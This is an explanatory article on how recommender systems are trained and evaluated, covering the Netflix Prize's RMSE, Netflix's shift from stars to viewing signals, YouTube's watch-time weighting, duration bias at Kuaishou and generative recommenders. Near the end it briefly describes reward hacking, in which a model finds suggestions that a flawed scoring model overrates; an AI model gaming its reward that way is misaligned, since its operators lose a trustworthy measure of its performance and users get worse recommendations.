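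Netflix released the winning predictions after the contest, and Slee (2009), in *Netflix Prize*, used them to calculate the remaining error for each of the 17,770 films. *Napoleon Dynamite* had an RMSE of 1.1934 over 116,362 ratings, the highest of any film with more than 50,000 ratings, and its squared error was nearly double the winners' average. After three years of work by thousands of teams, the film's error was still about what Bertoni had found. Slee notes that other films were harder to predict but had too few ratings to affect the total much. The overall RMSE includes the errors on *Napoleon Dynamite* but averages them with millions of easier cases, so a team could win without predicting the film's ratings well.

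### How consistently do people rate?

Part of the remaining error comes from the raters. If someone gives a film three stars on half the occasions when you ask her and four on the other half, the best possible prediction is 3.5, and it will be wrong by half a star every time. More generally, for one person and one film, the expected squared error has two parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = (\text{prediction} - \text{her average rating})^2 + \text{variance of her ratings}$$

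A better model can reduce only the first part of the error. The total can't fall below the second part, and estimating that part requires asking people to rate the same films again.

*I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) compared people's ratings with the same people's earlier ratings and found an RMSE between 0.557 and 0.8156, depending on the comparison. Those figures combine the noise in two ratings. If that noise is independent and equal in size, each rating contributes the total divided by the square root of two, or between 0.39 and 0.58 stars. A predictor that exactly matched each person's average opinion of every film would still have an RMSE of about that size. The lowest achievable RMSE may be higher, since people who remember their first rating will tend to repeat it, which hides some of the noise.

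This floor is well below the winning 0.8567. On these figures, inconsistency accounts for between a fifth and just under half of the winners' remaining squared error. This is compatible with Feuerverger and colleagues' judgement that the 10% target was close to the best anyone could do with the Netflix data, because the floor assumes perfect knowledge of what each person thinks on average, which no model could have got from a few hundred ratings and a date stamp. Some of the gap between 0.58 and 0.8567 is probably opinion that was consistent enough but couldn't be predicted from the available data. People in the re-rating study may also have been more careful than ordinary Netflix customers.

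Noise in ratings also makes it hard to tell which of two similarly accurate recommenders is better. *Probabilistic Perspectives on Collecting Human Uncertainty in Predictive Data Mining* (2017) treats each rating as one draw from a range of ratings the person might have given, so a recommender's RMSE also has a range of possible values. It compares an ideal recommender, which predicts each person's average over repeated ratings, with an artificially distorted copy, and examines how large the distortions must be before RMSE would rank the two in the wrong order less than 5% of the time. If the distortions are small, chance variation in the ratings can make the worse recommender look better.

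Before rounding, the winners of the Netflix Prize led The Ensemble by 0.00001 on a test of 1.4 million ratings. If the two teams' predictions typically differed by 0.02 stars, chance variation in the ratings would move the gap between their scores by about 0.000017 (0.02 divided by the square root of 1.4 million), which is more than the actual lead. The test could easily show that both teams had beaten Cinematch, but it could hardly show which team had the better model.

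### Accurate recommendations of little use

A recommender could predict every rating correctly and still give poor advice. *Being Accurate Is Not Enough* (McNee, Riedl and Konstan, 2006) gives the example of a travel recommender that suggests only places the user has already visited. It could rank those places perfectly by how much she enjoyed them, and so get a perfect score on an accuracy test using her past ratings, without helping her decide where to go next. Similarly, suggesting *The Godfather Part II* to someone who loves *The Godfather* may be of little use, because they have probably heard of it.

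RMSE adds up errors one film at a time, but people receive recommendations as a list. A user might give 4.6 stars to each of five films in one science-fiction series and 4.4 to a documentary, a comedy and two thrillers. Even if the system predicted these ratings exactly, its top five would all come from the series. That is more science fiction than she needs, and the whole list is useless if she wants something else. Replacing three of the series films with the documentary, the comedy and a thriller would lower the average rating by about a tenth of a star and make it much more likely that something suits her that evening.

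Ratings do not record the viewing occasion either. A person may give a harrowing three-hour war film five stars and still not want to watch it on a weeknight with a nine-year-old. Her rating is honest, but predicting it correctly would be little help in choosing what to watch that night.

By 2012 these complaints were widely accepted. Amatriain, Castells and colleagues (2012), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Recommendation Utility Evaluation*, report a general consensus among participants that RMSE was an inadequate stand-in for user satisfaction. Participants agreed less on what should replace it, and their discussion suggested that the right measure depends on what the user is trying to do. Someone looking for a particular kind of item mainly needs accuracy and some variety, while someone who wants to discover things needs novelty and surprise. One paper at the workshop separated four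 tasks (deciding, comparing, discovering and exploring) and proposed a different measure for each. Predicted star ratings seem best suited to deciding, as when a customer already has a film in mind and wants to know whether she will like it.

*What recommenders recommend* (2013) cites laboratory studies and live experiments in which more accurate predictions did not always mean that people thought the recommendations were better or that a shop sold more. Ranking measures are closer to the task of recommending, but they also rely on records of what people did under an older system. Wilm and Normann's 2025 result at OTTO is encouraging for a shop that wants to choose between models before a live test, but it does not show whether customers were glad of what they bought.

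## Why did Netflix stop ranking by predicted stars?

Netflix launched streaming in 2007, while the contest was still running. Once it could record what people played, it gradually stopped ranking by predicted rating. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* (2012) quotes Netflix's engineers explaining that they had put two of the contest's algorithms to use. Its headline, however, gives a popular version of the story, which leaves out the shift to streaming and says Netflix paid a million dollars for an algorithm it never used.

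### What Netflix kept from the contest

*Netflix Recommendations* (Amatriain and Basilico, 2012) reports that the winners of the 2007 Progress Prize gave Netflix the source code for their 107 algorithms, and Netflix examined the best two. Matrix factorisation had an RMSE of 0.8914, a restricted Boltzmann machine had 0.8990, and a simple blend of the two reached 0.88. The code could handle only 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than 5 billion, and it could not adapt as members added new ones. Netflix's engineers solved both problems and put both algorithms into production. Amatriain's *Big & Personal* reports that they were still in use in August 2013.

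A score of 0.88 is about 7.5% below Cinematch's, so two models achieved roughly three-quarters of the improvement that eventually won the million dollars. The last quarter took two more years and hundreds more models. Netflix tested some of the new methods offline and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. It still considered the prize "a great return on investment", counting the publicity and the people it attracted as well as the algorithms.

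By 2015 the contest's algorithms played a smaller role at Netflix. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt list the predicted star rating among the "evidence" that Netflix displayed about a title, along with the synopsis, the cast and any awards. Other algorithms decided where on the screen the title went. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues report in *Deep learning for recommender systems* that Boltzmann machines did not spread much further, because their unstable training made them hard to adapt to anything except rating prediction. Matrix factorisation, which can learn from plays as well as stars, lasted longer. According to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Netflix still relied on it in 2015 and has since moved to newer methods.

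### Choosing something to watch now

Netflix's DVD customers filled a queue with discs that would arrive over the following days and weeks. They chose carefully because exchanging a disc took more than a day. Netflix could not observe the viewing, so a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a disc at all. Streaming members want something to watch immediately and can abandon it after ten minutes. Netflix records how much they watched, on what device, at what time of day and where on the screen they found the title. It also records which recommendations they saw and did not play. A skipped recommendation is better evidence than a missing star rating, because a member who has passed over a title ten times has at least had the chance to choose it.

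Ratings had not dried up. In early 2012 members were still adding 4 million a day, so a shortage of stars does not explain the change. Amatriain and Basilico give a different reason: ranking by predicted rating alone can fill the screen with titles that are too niche or unfamiliar, and can leave out titles a member would happily watch without rating them highly. Netflix came to define its aim as the probability that a member chooses a title and enjoys it enough to come back to the service. That probability has two parts:

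$$P(\text{play and return}) = P(\text{play}) \times P(\text{return} \mid \text{play})$$

A predicted rating mainly helps estimate whether a member will like a title once she plays it. Suppose the system predicts 4.7 stars for a documentary and 3.4 for a comedy. If she has a 4% chance of playing the documentary tonight, and a 90% chance of then liking it enough to return, the chance of both is 3.6%. If the figures for the comedy are 20% and 70%, the chance of both is 14%, so the comedy should rank well above the documentary.

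Amatriain and Basilico illustrate the repair with a very simple ranking score:

$$f(u,v) = w_1\,p(v) + w_2\,r(u,v) + b$$

Here $p(v)$ is the popularity of video $v$, $r(u,v)$ is the rating the system predicts user $u$ would give it, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. The constant $b$ is the same for every title, so it doesn't affect the order. Engineers could try many pairs of weights in live tests, or a learning algorithm could find the pair that best separates good choices from bad ones in past data. If the examples of good choices are videos that members played, the system is trained to predict behaviour, and the predicted rating is one of its inputs. Adding other inputs, such as how members respond to what they see on screen, can then improve the ranking without making any star prediction more accurate. Netflix found that some of the inputs it tried helped enormously and others did nothing.

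Popularity probably helps because people decide quickly. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt cite consumer research suggesting that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, after looking at 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them in detail. They also show two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*. The list that gave more weight to popular titles did better in an A/B test, although the other includes the original version of the series and looks more relevant to most people.

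### Subscriptions, cancellations and hours

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt defend Netflix's use of behaviour as a target by arguing that subscription revenue follows the value members get. In 2015 that revenue came entirely from monthly fees, so it depended on how many people joined, cancelled and rejoined. Better recommendations might help with all three, but a test measures only cancellations well, because word of mouth reaches people outside the test. Netflix tried to estimate word of mouth by comparing countries where it had made a long-term change with countries where it had not. A change might bring in about as many members as it kept from cancelling, though Gomez-Uribe and Hunt call the figures "quite unreliable". They thought personalisation and recommendations together saved Netflix more than a billion dollars a year.

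The argument is strongest for members who are close to cancelling. Suppose the fee is 15 dollars a month, and the service is worth 16 dollars a month to one member and 60 to another. A change that cut the second member's benefit to 40 dollars would make her much worse off, but she would still renew, so Netflix would lose nothing unless she complained to her friends. Members also renew the service as a whole, so someone may stay for one series while regretting many of her other evenings. Still, a company that depends on renewals has less reason to seek an extra hour of viewing than one that sells adverts by the view. That difference has narrowed since Netflix introduced a cheaper plan with adverts in 2022.

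Retention is also hard to measure. Monthly cancellations were in the low single digits as a percentage, and many of them came from failed payments. To see why a test needs about two million members per group, suppose half the members stay and each group has $n$ people. The difference between the two groups' retention rates then varies by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

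Engineers usually treat a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 times this figure. A difference of 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, meets that threshold only when $n$ is at least about 1.92 million. Even then, a true improvement of that size would pass only about half the time. Amatriain and Basilico wrote in 2012 that tests usually had thousands of members. With 10,000 in each group, the smallest detectable change is about 1.4 percentage points, far more than anyone could expect from adjusting a ranking formula.

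Netflix used viewing hours as a proxy for retention because they respond more readily, and also used them to check retention results. When a test raised retention but not viewing, the engineers assumed the result was due to chance and ran the test again, and the gain usually failed to repeat. This caution is reasonable with such noisy data, but a change that helped people find one good film and then stop watching could also raise retention without raising viewing, and it would have to succeed twice to be accepted.

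Netflix kept each member on the same version throughout a test, which lasted months, so that it could measure the version's effect on cancellations. The engineers preferred to test on new members because existing ones may respond to the novelty of a changed screen, which shows them titles they had overlooked and gives a temporary boost. However, new members had a free first month, so Netflix couldn't measure retention accurately until a month after the last of them joined. Changes often increased plays in one row of the homepage without increasing total viewing, because members played less from other rows.

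Counting hours favours long series, as Gomez-Uribe and Hunt warned. A show with 60 hour-long episodes can contribute as much viewing as 30 or 40 films, although the system needed to make only one good suggestion. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment in which a better Netflix recommender raised viewing hours by 0.37%, plays by 0.62%, days with at least one play by 0.21% and the number of distinct titles played by 1.2%. The choice of measure therefore still matters, since the effect on titles was about three times the effect on hours. The paper's explanation is that the system replaced some poorly matched hits with moderately popular titles that suited people better.

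### Offline gains that disappeared

Because live tests took months, Netflix used offline metrics to decide what was worth testing. In 2012 these still included RMSE alongside several ranking measures, but Amatriain and Basilico treated them all only as indications of what a live test might show. In a ten-week effort to improve the "Top 10" row, the company tested six ideas a week on members and recorded how offline and live results compared.

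The gap between offline results and A/B test results widened when Netflix adopted deep learning, which uses neural networks with several layers. At first, the new models barely outperformed well-tuned older methods. Their advantage grew when engineers added richer data, such as the time of each play. In one model, exact timestamps improved offline ranking by more than 30 percentage points compared with coarse time categories. Yet Steck and colleagues found that large offline gains sometimes vanished in A/B tests, and in rare cases the new model did worse than the old one.

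Offline scores can mislead because they are based on past plays, which reflect the old system's recommendations. This puts rankings very different from the old one at the greatest disadvantage. Offline scores can also mislead because predicting a play is different from causing one. Suppose a member watches an episode of the same sitcom every night. A model that puts the sitcom first will predict her next play almost perfectly and raise the offline score, but it won't change what she watches because she would have found the sitcom anyway.

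Steck and his colleagues add that plays may track long-term satisfaction for modest changes but not for large ones. A weak model never increases plays enough to reveal the difference, whereas a powerful model given "the wrong problem to solve" solves it more accurately. Live conditions also differ from the training data. A model that uses exact timestamps must always predict for a later time than any in its training data, so Netflix retrains such models regularly.

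Netflix's engineers responded by revising both their metrics and their models over a series of live tests. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) continues that work. It estimates how much engagement would have occurred without a particular title or model decision, and counts only the difference between that and the actual engagement. In the sitcom example, the recommendation would count for almost nothing. The estimates agreed with A/B tests at Netflix, which makes them more useful than a plain count of plays for comparing models, though they still measure engagement.

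### From stars to thumbs

Netflix had stopped relying on predicted stars for its rankings years before it removed them from the screen. In March 2017 Todd Yellin, its vice-president of product, announced that thumbs up and thumbs down would replace stars. According to his figures, reported by Variety, thumbs drew 200% more ratings in a 2016 test with hundreds of thousands of members. In *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, Netflix attributed the change to confusion about what the stars meant. Members knew star ratings from shopping sites and thought the number beside a title was an average of everyone's opinions, when it was a personal prediction. A "% Match" score replaced the predicted stars. A thumbs-down now removed a title from the member's homepage, and Netflix continued to use the stars people had already given.

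People were more willing to rate with thumbs, giving three times as many ratings, but a thumb is not necessarily as informative as a star rating. A member could no longer distinguish a film she quite liked from one she loved. Netflix later restored some of that distinction with a "two thumbs up" option, according to Predictive Analytics World. YouTube had moved from stars to thumbs in 2009, after finding that its users seldom gave two, three or four stars, according to Prototypr.

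Yellin also argued that stars were a poor guide to viewing. Members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often. "What you do versus what you say you like are different things," he said. He considered behaviour the more important signal.

The same facts support two readings. Perhaps people rated documentaries as the sort of person they hoped to be, and their viewing showed what they enjoyed. This reading relies on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. Or perhaps the stars reflected people's considered opinions, which they ignored when they were tired and chose on impulse. The writer Tom Vanderbilt, quoted by MediaPost, observed that people "watched situationally" and often settled for something undemanding after a hard day at work. A reader commenting under Variety's report objected that viewing figures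 don't necessarily show whether people liked what they watched. Another said they played "fluff" on repeat in the background but watched a good programme once, with full attention.

Members' ratings and their viewing may not conflict. Someone can sincerely think a documentary is better than a comedy and still reasonably want the comedy on most nights. Yellin's comparison cannot distinguish between the three explanations, because all of them predict high ratings for documentaries and more viewing of comedies. Asking members the next morning whether they were glad of what they had watched would help, as would testing whether people shown more documentaries keep their subscriptions longer. Yellin's case for relying on behaviour, as Variety reported it, included neither kind of evidence.

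### The signals Netflix uses now

According to Netflix's current help page, its recommendations use viewing history, ratings, time of day, preferred languages, device and how long a member watched a title. The system gives more weight to recent activity and does not use age or gender. The page first describes estimating how likely members are to enjoy a title, but its stated goal for improving the system is to predict what they are "most likely to watch".

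Netflix no longer counts every play equally. ZenML's summary of the company's 2025 work on a large shared model of member behaviour gives the example of a five-minute trailer, which should carry less weight than a two-hour film. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer ranker built on a large language model, which reads a member's history as text. Its training data include plays, their duration, abandoned titles and thumbs ratings. Long plays and strong approval given through thumbs ratings both count as successes, while the engineers leave very short plays and stray clicks out of the history. The engineers define the goal as long-term "member utility", a proxy for satisfaction and retention, and use several reward signals to weight the training towards it. In a large A/B test, the new ranker beat the existing one on Netflix's main live metrics.

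## How is a system trained to predict clicks and watch time?

Netflix's newer ranker learns from plays, play length and thumbs ratings together, while a simpler system learns from clicks alone. Each time a service shows someone an item (an impression), it can store a training example with facts about the user, the item and the moment, plus a label of 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. The click log therefore includes items the user saw and ignored, but not items the system never showed them.

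### Turning clicks into probabilities

The usual starting point is logistic regression, which multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$z = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \cdots + \beta_m x_m, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_m$ are the facts expressed as numbers, such as how many of a channel's videos she has watched. Training sets the weights, the $\beta$s, and $p$ is the predicted probability of a click. The formula can also be written as $p/(1-p) = e^z$, where the left-hand side is the odds of a click. If $z$ is −3, the odds are about 0.05 and the probability is 4.7%. A fact that adds 0.7 to $z$ roughly doubles the odds and raises the probability to 9.1%. A modern system may compute $z$ with a neural network and still convert it to a probability in this way.

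Training looks for the weights that give the lowest log loss over $N$ impressions, where $y_j$ is the label of impression $j$:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[y_j \ln p_j + (1-y_j)\ln(1-p_j)\right]$$

Under log loss, a prediction of 5% gives a loss of about 3.0 if the user clicks and 0.05 if she doesn't. Suppose that 5 out of 100 similar impressions lead to a click. Predicting 5% for each gives a total loss of 19.9, compared with 24.0 for predicting 1% and 29.2 for predicting 20%. The loss is lowest when the prediction matches the actual click rate. The same is true of squared error, the basis of RMSE. However, squared error never exceeds 1 for a single impression, while log loss grows without limit as the probability assigned to the actual outcome approaches zero.

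### From views to watch time

A system that ranks videos by predicted clicks promotes whatever makes people click. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, an account by YouTube, gives an example of what the company learned in 2011. A tennis fan wants highlights of that year's Wimbledon match and clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise footage, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next video she tries is also a fan talking. If she finds the footage on her fifth attempt, YouTube has gained five views. The click log records all five as successes, so a model trained on it will recommend the next tennis fan the same four videos that disappointed her.

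In 2012, YouTube began favouring videos that increased the time a viewer would spend on the site, counting both the next video and later ones. *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* acknowledged that the earlier system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks. Watch time rose immediately after the change, and a later account says that views fell by 20% at once. Views may have fallen because people found what they wanted on the first attempt, or because the system steered them towards longer videos. The totals for views and watch time don't show which explanation is right.

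YouTube reasoned that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". It also told creators that more watching meant more revenue. The premise works well for the tennis fan, who leaves a misleading video within seconds, but badly for the cyclist, who learns how to silence her brake in two minutes and closes the app. YouTube later conceded that "not all watchtime is equal", in an account whose writer recalled staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. In September 2026, PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported an interview in which YouTube's Todd Beaupré described a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. Beaupré said that no metric is a good indicator of value by itself, and YouTube now combines several.

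Creators had already begun to adapt by the time of the 2012 post. Some were making their videos shorter so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one. YouTube told them this wouldn't help, because the system measured how much a video added to the whole viewing session. Others were making longer videos to collect more watch time, and YouTube warned them that viewers may give up on a comedy sketch that drags. This is good advice about padding, but it doesn't show that creators were wrong to think length mattered.

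YouTube also uses watch time to compare titles and thumbnails. Creators can test up to three versions for a video, and YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* explains that the one with the highest watch time wins, because a good thumbnail also keeps people from clicking on the wrong video. PPC Land specifies the measure as watch time per impression, which is the click rate multiplied by the average minutes watched after a click. A misleading thumbnail raises the click rate but lowers the average minutes watched. Video length can't decide the result of these tests because every version leads to the same video, but it can affect the result when a system ranks different videos by watch time.

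### Weighting clicks by minutes

To rank by watch time, a system needs to estimate how many minutes an impression will produce, counting an ignored video as zero. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) does this with weighted logistic regression. In training, each clicked impression gets a weight equal to the minutes watched, and each unclicked one gets a weight of 1. A 15-minute viewing therefore counts as much as 15 ignored impressions.

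Take a large group of impressions that look identical to the model. A share $p$ of them lead to a click, and each click leads to $w$ minutes of viewing on average. If the model's output for the group is $q$, the average weighted log loss is

$$-\left[\,p\,w \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)\,\right]$$

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when $pw/q = (1-p)/(1-q)$. Rearranging gives the odds that the model learns:

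$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p\,w}{1-p}$$

The expected watch time per impression is $pw$, so the learned odds equal the expected watch time divided by $1-p$. When clicks are rare, $1-p$ is nearly 1 and the odds are close to the expected watch time. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, put YouTube's click rate at around 1%, which would make the estimate about 1% too high. Since the odds equal $e^z$, YouTube's live system could skip the squeezing step and use $e^z$ as its prediction, as *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* notes in its derivation.

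Here are two invented videos:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a click | 20% | 4% |
| Minutes watched after a click | 2 | 15 |
| Expected minutes per impression | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Learned odds | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Videos A and B each get 100 impressions. A gets 20 clicks and 40 minutes of viewing, while B gets 4 clicks and 60 minutes. Ranking by clicks puts A far ahead, but ranking by watch time puts B first. The learned odds overstate A's expected minutes by 25% and B's by about 4%, but B still ranks higher.

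When clicks are more frequent, using the watch-time-weighted odds to estimate expected watch time can put videos in the wrong order. A video with a 60% chance of a click and two minutes of viewing has an expected watch time of 1.2 minutes but weighted odds of 3.0. A video with a 10% chance of a click and 15 minutes of viewing has a longer expected watch time, 1.5 minutes, but weighted odds of only 1.67, so it is ranked lower. If every video had the same click probability, all the estimates would be too high by the same factor and the order would be correct.

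*Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* also tests the approximation on 100,000 simulated impressions. With a click probability of 0.1%, the estimate is within about 0.1% of the true average. With a probability of 50%, the estimate is 12.6, double the true average of 6.3. Engineers often discard many of the unclicked impressions before training, which makes clicks look common and can accidentally cause this error. Correcting the weights of the remaining examples solves the problem. In a simulated training set with as many clicks as non-clicks, the corrected estimate was 0.609 and the true value was 0.602.

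Short-video feeds need a different version of YouTube's method, because each video starts playing as soon as it appears, without a click. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) calls click-through rate a misleading proxy for satisfaction on such feeds. To adapt the method to Kuaishou, Zhan and his colleagues counted a viewing as a success if it lasted longer than 60% of all viewings. This made about 40% of the examples successes, far too many for the approximation to hold. To correct for this, they predicted the probability of success, $p$, separately and multiplied the odds by $1-p$.

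### Longer videos collect more minutes

Watch time tends to favour longer videos, a problem known as duration bias. If most people give up on a five-minute video after 40 seconds but watch a 20-second clip to the end, the clip seems to be the better match, yet the longer video gets twice the watch time. In a sample of more than 20 billion records from Kuaishou, Zhan and colleagues found that watch time rose with video length. Over 11 months, the platform's recommendations also shifted steadily towards long videos. YouTube's weighting can worsen this bias, because long viewings count for more in training and the model learns less from short ones.

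Zhan and his colleagues wanted to stop the large number of long videos in the data, and their large watch times, from distorting the model's estimate of how well a video suits a user. They didn't want to remove every effect of length, because longer videos do take longer to watch and a system that aims at watch time has to account for that. Their method sorts the training examples by video length and divides them into groups of equal size. Within each group, it replaces each watch time with its percentile, the share of viewings in that group that were the same length or shorter. Watching all of the 20-second clip might be at the 80th percentile of its group, and watching 40 seconds of the five-minute video at the 35th percentile of its group. A single model then learns to predict percentiles for videos of every length by minimising squared error.

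Before ranking, the system converts each predicted percentile back into time, using the watch times in that video's group. The 80th percentile might mean 20 seconds for a short clip and four minutes for a five-minute video. If a user seems equally interested in both, the longer one still ranks first, because the correction improves the estimate of her interest but the platform still ranks by watch time.

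The table compares four methods on Kuaishou's data. The first predicts watch time directly by minimising squared error. The third column shows how often each method put two viewings in the right order. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Pairs in the right order | Watch time in live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regression | 28.2 | 68.4% | Baseline |
| Weighted logistic regression | 65.7 | 69.4% | +0.184% |
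| Percentiles, no grouping by length | 36.5 | 70.8% | Not tested |
| Percentiles, 30 length groups | 26.5 | 71.5% | +0.746% |

The live test ran each method on 5% of Kuaishou's users, more than 15 million people, for 24 hours. Kuaishou adopted the last method, whose gain was large for a platform where a typical improvement to the algorithm adds about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. A one-day test can't measure whether people came back more often, and Zhan and his colleagues did not ask users whether they preferred the new selection.

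Grouping by length probably explains only part of the improvement. Most of the gain in ordering appeared when the model predicted percentiles without any grouping, and the live test covered only the complete method. Percentiles help because they limit the influence of a few extremely long viewings. Grouping did reduce the absolute error, from 36.5 to 26.9 with ten groups. The ordering was best with 20 or 30 groups and worse with 100, because each group then had fewer examples for estimating its percentiles.

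Engineers may judge a watch-time model by RMSE or absolute error, much as Netflix judged the entries to its contest. As with star ratings, a lower error doesn't guarantee a better order. Weighted logistic regression had more than twice the absolute error of direct regression, but it ordered videos slightly better and produced more viewing. Watch-time models therefore differ from the Netflix Prize entries in what they predict, which is minutes instead of opinions, and in how engineers measure their errors.

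### One number or a range of outcomes

Watch times for the same video can be sharply divided. If 80% of users leave after three seconds and 20% watch for a minute, the average is 14.4 seconds, although no user watched for that long. Real watch times are often split in this way. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* describes a mass of near-zero viewings, a long tail of rare long ones, and separate peaks for skips, partial views, complete views and replays. It models them with a blend of exponential and bell-shaped curves instead of a single number.

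A system that ranks purely by expected watch time needs only an accurate average. It would give the same score to a video that everyone watches for 14.4 seconds and one that some people skip immediately but others watch for long enough to bring the average to 14.4 seconds. The difference matters to a platform that wants to avoid showing people videos they immediately skip. *Beyond a Scalar* (2026) argues that the average hides this difference, even when the video's length is also known. Its method divides viewings into four types of event and predicts a distribution of watch times, using only the watch times and video lengths that platforms already record.

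Estimating the distribution is also difficult. In *FlowTime*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that direct regression pulls predictions towards the average, while methods that sort watch times into ordered bins lose precision at the edges of the bins. They add that people equally interested in a video may watch it for different lengths of time out of habit. Forty seconds from someone who usually skips after five may be a stronger sign of interest than a full viewing by someone who lets everything play. *FlowTime* therefore accounts for these habits in its predictions.

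### Predicting the next video

Generative recommenders, the single models that are replacing parts of the older cascade, treat a person's history as a sequence and predict the next item, much as a language model predicts the next word. A catalogue of billions of videos is too large to give each one its own word, so engineers describe each item by a short series of codes called a semantic ID. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) gives each item three codes, each with 256 possible values, and similar items share their first codes.

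*What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) gives the typical training objective. If the next item in a user's history has codes $c_1$ to $c_L$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln P\left(c_l \mid \text{history}, c_1, \ldots, c_{l-1}\right)$$

This is log loss again, with many possible answers instead of two. If the model gives the three correct codes probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the item's probability is their product, 1%, and the loss is about 4.6. The formula doesn't determine which items belong in the history. If engineers include every click, the model learns to predict clicks, including those on misleading thumbnails.

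*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes YouTube's version, which trains on clicked videos but multiplies each video's loss by a handcrafted reward. This reward serves the same purpose as minutes watched in the 2016 method. In practice, because training takes a lot of compute, the engineers use the reward to choose which clicks to include, then weight those clicks equally. The reward is based on signals of both engagement and satisfaction, but the engineers do not publish the formula.

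For long videos, the click-through rate on the new model's recommendations was 1.42 times that of the older retrieval model, and people watched 1.32 times as large a fraction of each video. The time per view was 0.72 times as long, which suggests that the model was choosing shorter videos. Multiplying 1.42 by 0.72 gives about 1.02, so despite the large increase in clicks, watch time per impression was almost the same under both models. In live experiments, adding the new model's candidates raised YouTube's satisfaction metric by 0.06% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts, compared with adding the same number from the older model.

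Kuaishou's model in *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) first learned to predict videos that the app had shown people, most of which the old system had picked. Imitating the old system could not take the model far beyond it, so the engineers added two steps. They dropped the half of the viewing sessions with the shortest play times, and they used reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own suggestions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To produce the scores, they trained a second model with log loss on several actions, including clicks, long views and likes. The new system handled about a quarter of requests and raised time spent in Kuaishou's main app by 0.54%.

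*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) replaces the second model's scores with what users did. It compares each play time with the same user's earlier play times for videos of similar length. If a user watches 25 seconds of a 40-second clip, and watched 17 of her last 20 clips of similar length for 25 seconds or less, the score is 0.85. Viewings that score in the top quarter of a training batch count as +1, a "dislike" counts as −1, and training ignores everything else. Unlike Zhan and his colleagues' method, this one doesn't convert the percentile back into time, so a long video gets no extra credit for its length. It also adjusts for the personal habits that concern Ma and his colleagues.

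The results depended on which system's recommendations supplied the training examples. When all the examples came from the older system, watch time on the main app rose by 1.05% over the first OneRec, but views fell by 0.9% and comments by 5%. When the engineers included videos that OneRec itself had recommended, watch time rose by 0.65%, views by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%. The report argues that rewards based on real behaviour prevent reward hacking, in which a model finds suggestions that a flawed scoring model overrates. Using real play times removes that flaw, but a viewer who waits 40 seconds for a payoff that never comes can still count as +1 unless she presses "dislike".

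## How are many predicted actions combined into one ranking?

Large platforms predict many actions for each item and combine the predictions into one ranking score. For example, a viewer who sits through a disappointing clip has a long play time, but she probably doesn't press "like", share the clip or follow its creator. Predicting those actions too gives a platform a better chance of telling her apart from someone who enjoyed it. The predictions often put different items first, so the final ranking depends on the weight each prediction gets.

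### Many predictions from one model

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe the system that ordered the videos YouTube suggests beside the one a person is watching. They argue that no single behaviour, such as clicking, rating or commenting, reflects a video's true value to the user. For each of a few hundred candidate videos, the system predicted engagement, which covered clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction, which included whether the viewer would press "like" and what rating they would give.

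Running a separate model for every action would take a lot of computation, and a model trained only on likes would have few examples. The usual solution is one network in which all the predictions share the lower layers and each has its own small branch on top. Sharing layers can make the predictions worse when two actions have little to do with each other (*Zhao 2019*, a set of reading notes on the paper).

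YouTube's engineers used a "mixture of experts", several small networks that all process the same information about the viewer and the video. Each prediction has its own gate, a set of weights that add up to one and control how much the prediction draws from each expert. The click prediction might draw 70% from one expert, and the rating prediction mostly from another. Training sets both the gates and the experts. In about 20% of training runs, the gates gave weight to only a few experts. The engineers fixed this by randomly switching off each gate weight 10% of the time during training.

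In live tests, a model with four experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.20% and a survey-based satisfaction measure by 1.22%, compared with a shared network that used the same amount of computation. A larger model with eight experts raised them by 0.45% and 3.07%. Part of that gain came from size alone, since enlarging the shared network to match raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%.

To combine the predictions, the engineers multiplied them together, with a weight on each one that they tuned by hand. They did not publish the formula, but a standard version for predictions $s_1$ to $s_k$ is

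$$\text{score} = s_1^{w_1} \times s_2^{w_2} \times \cdots \times s_k^{w_k}$$

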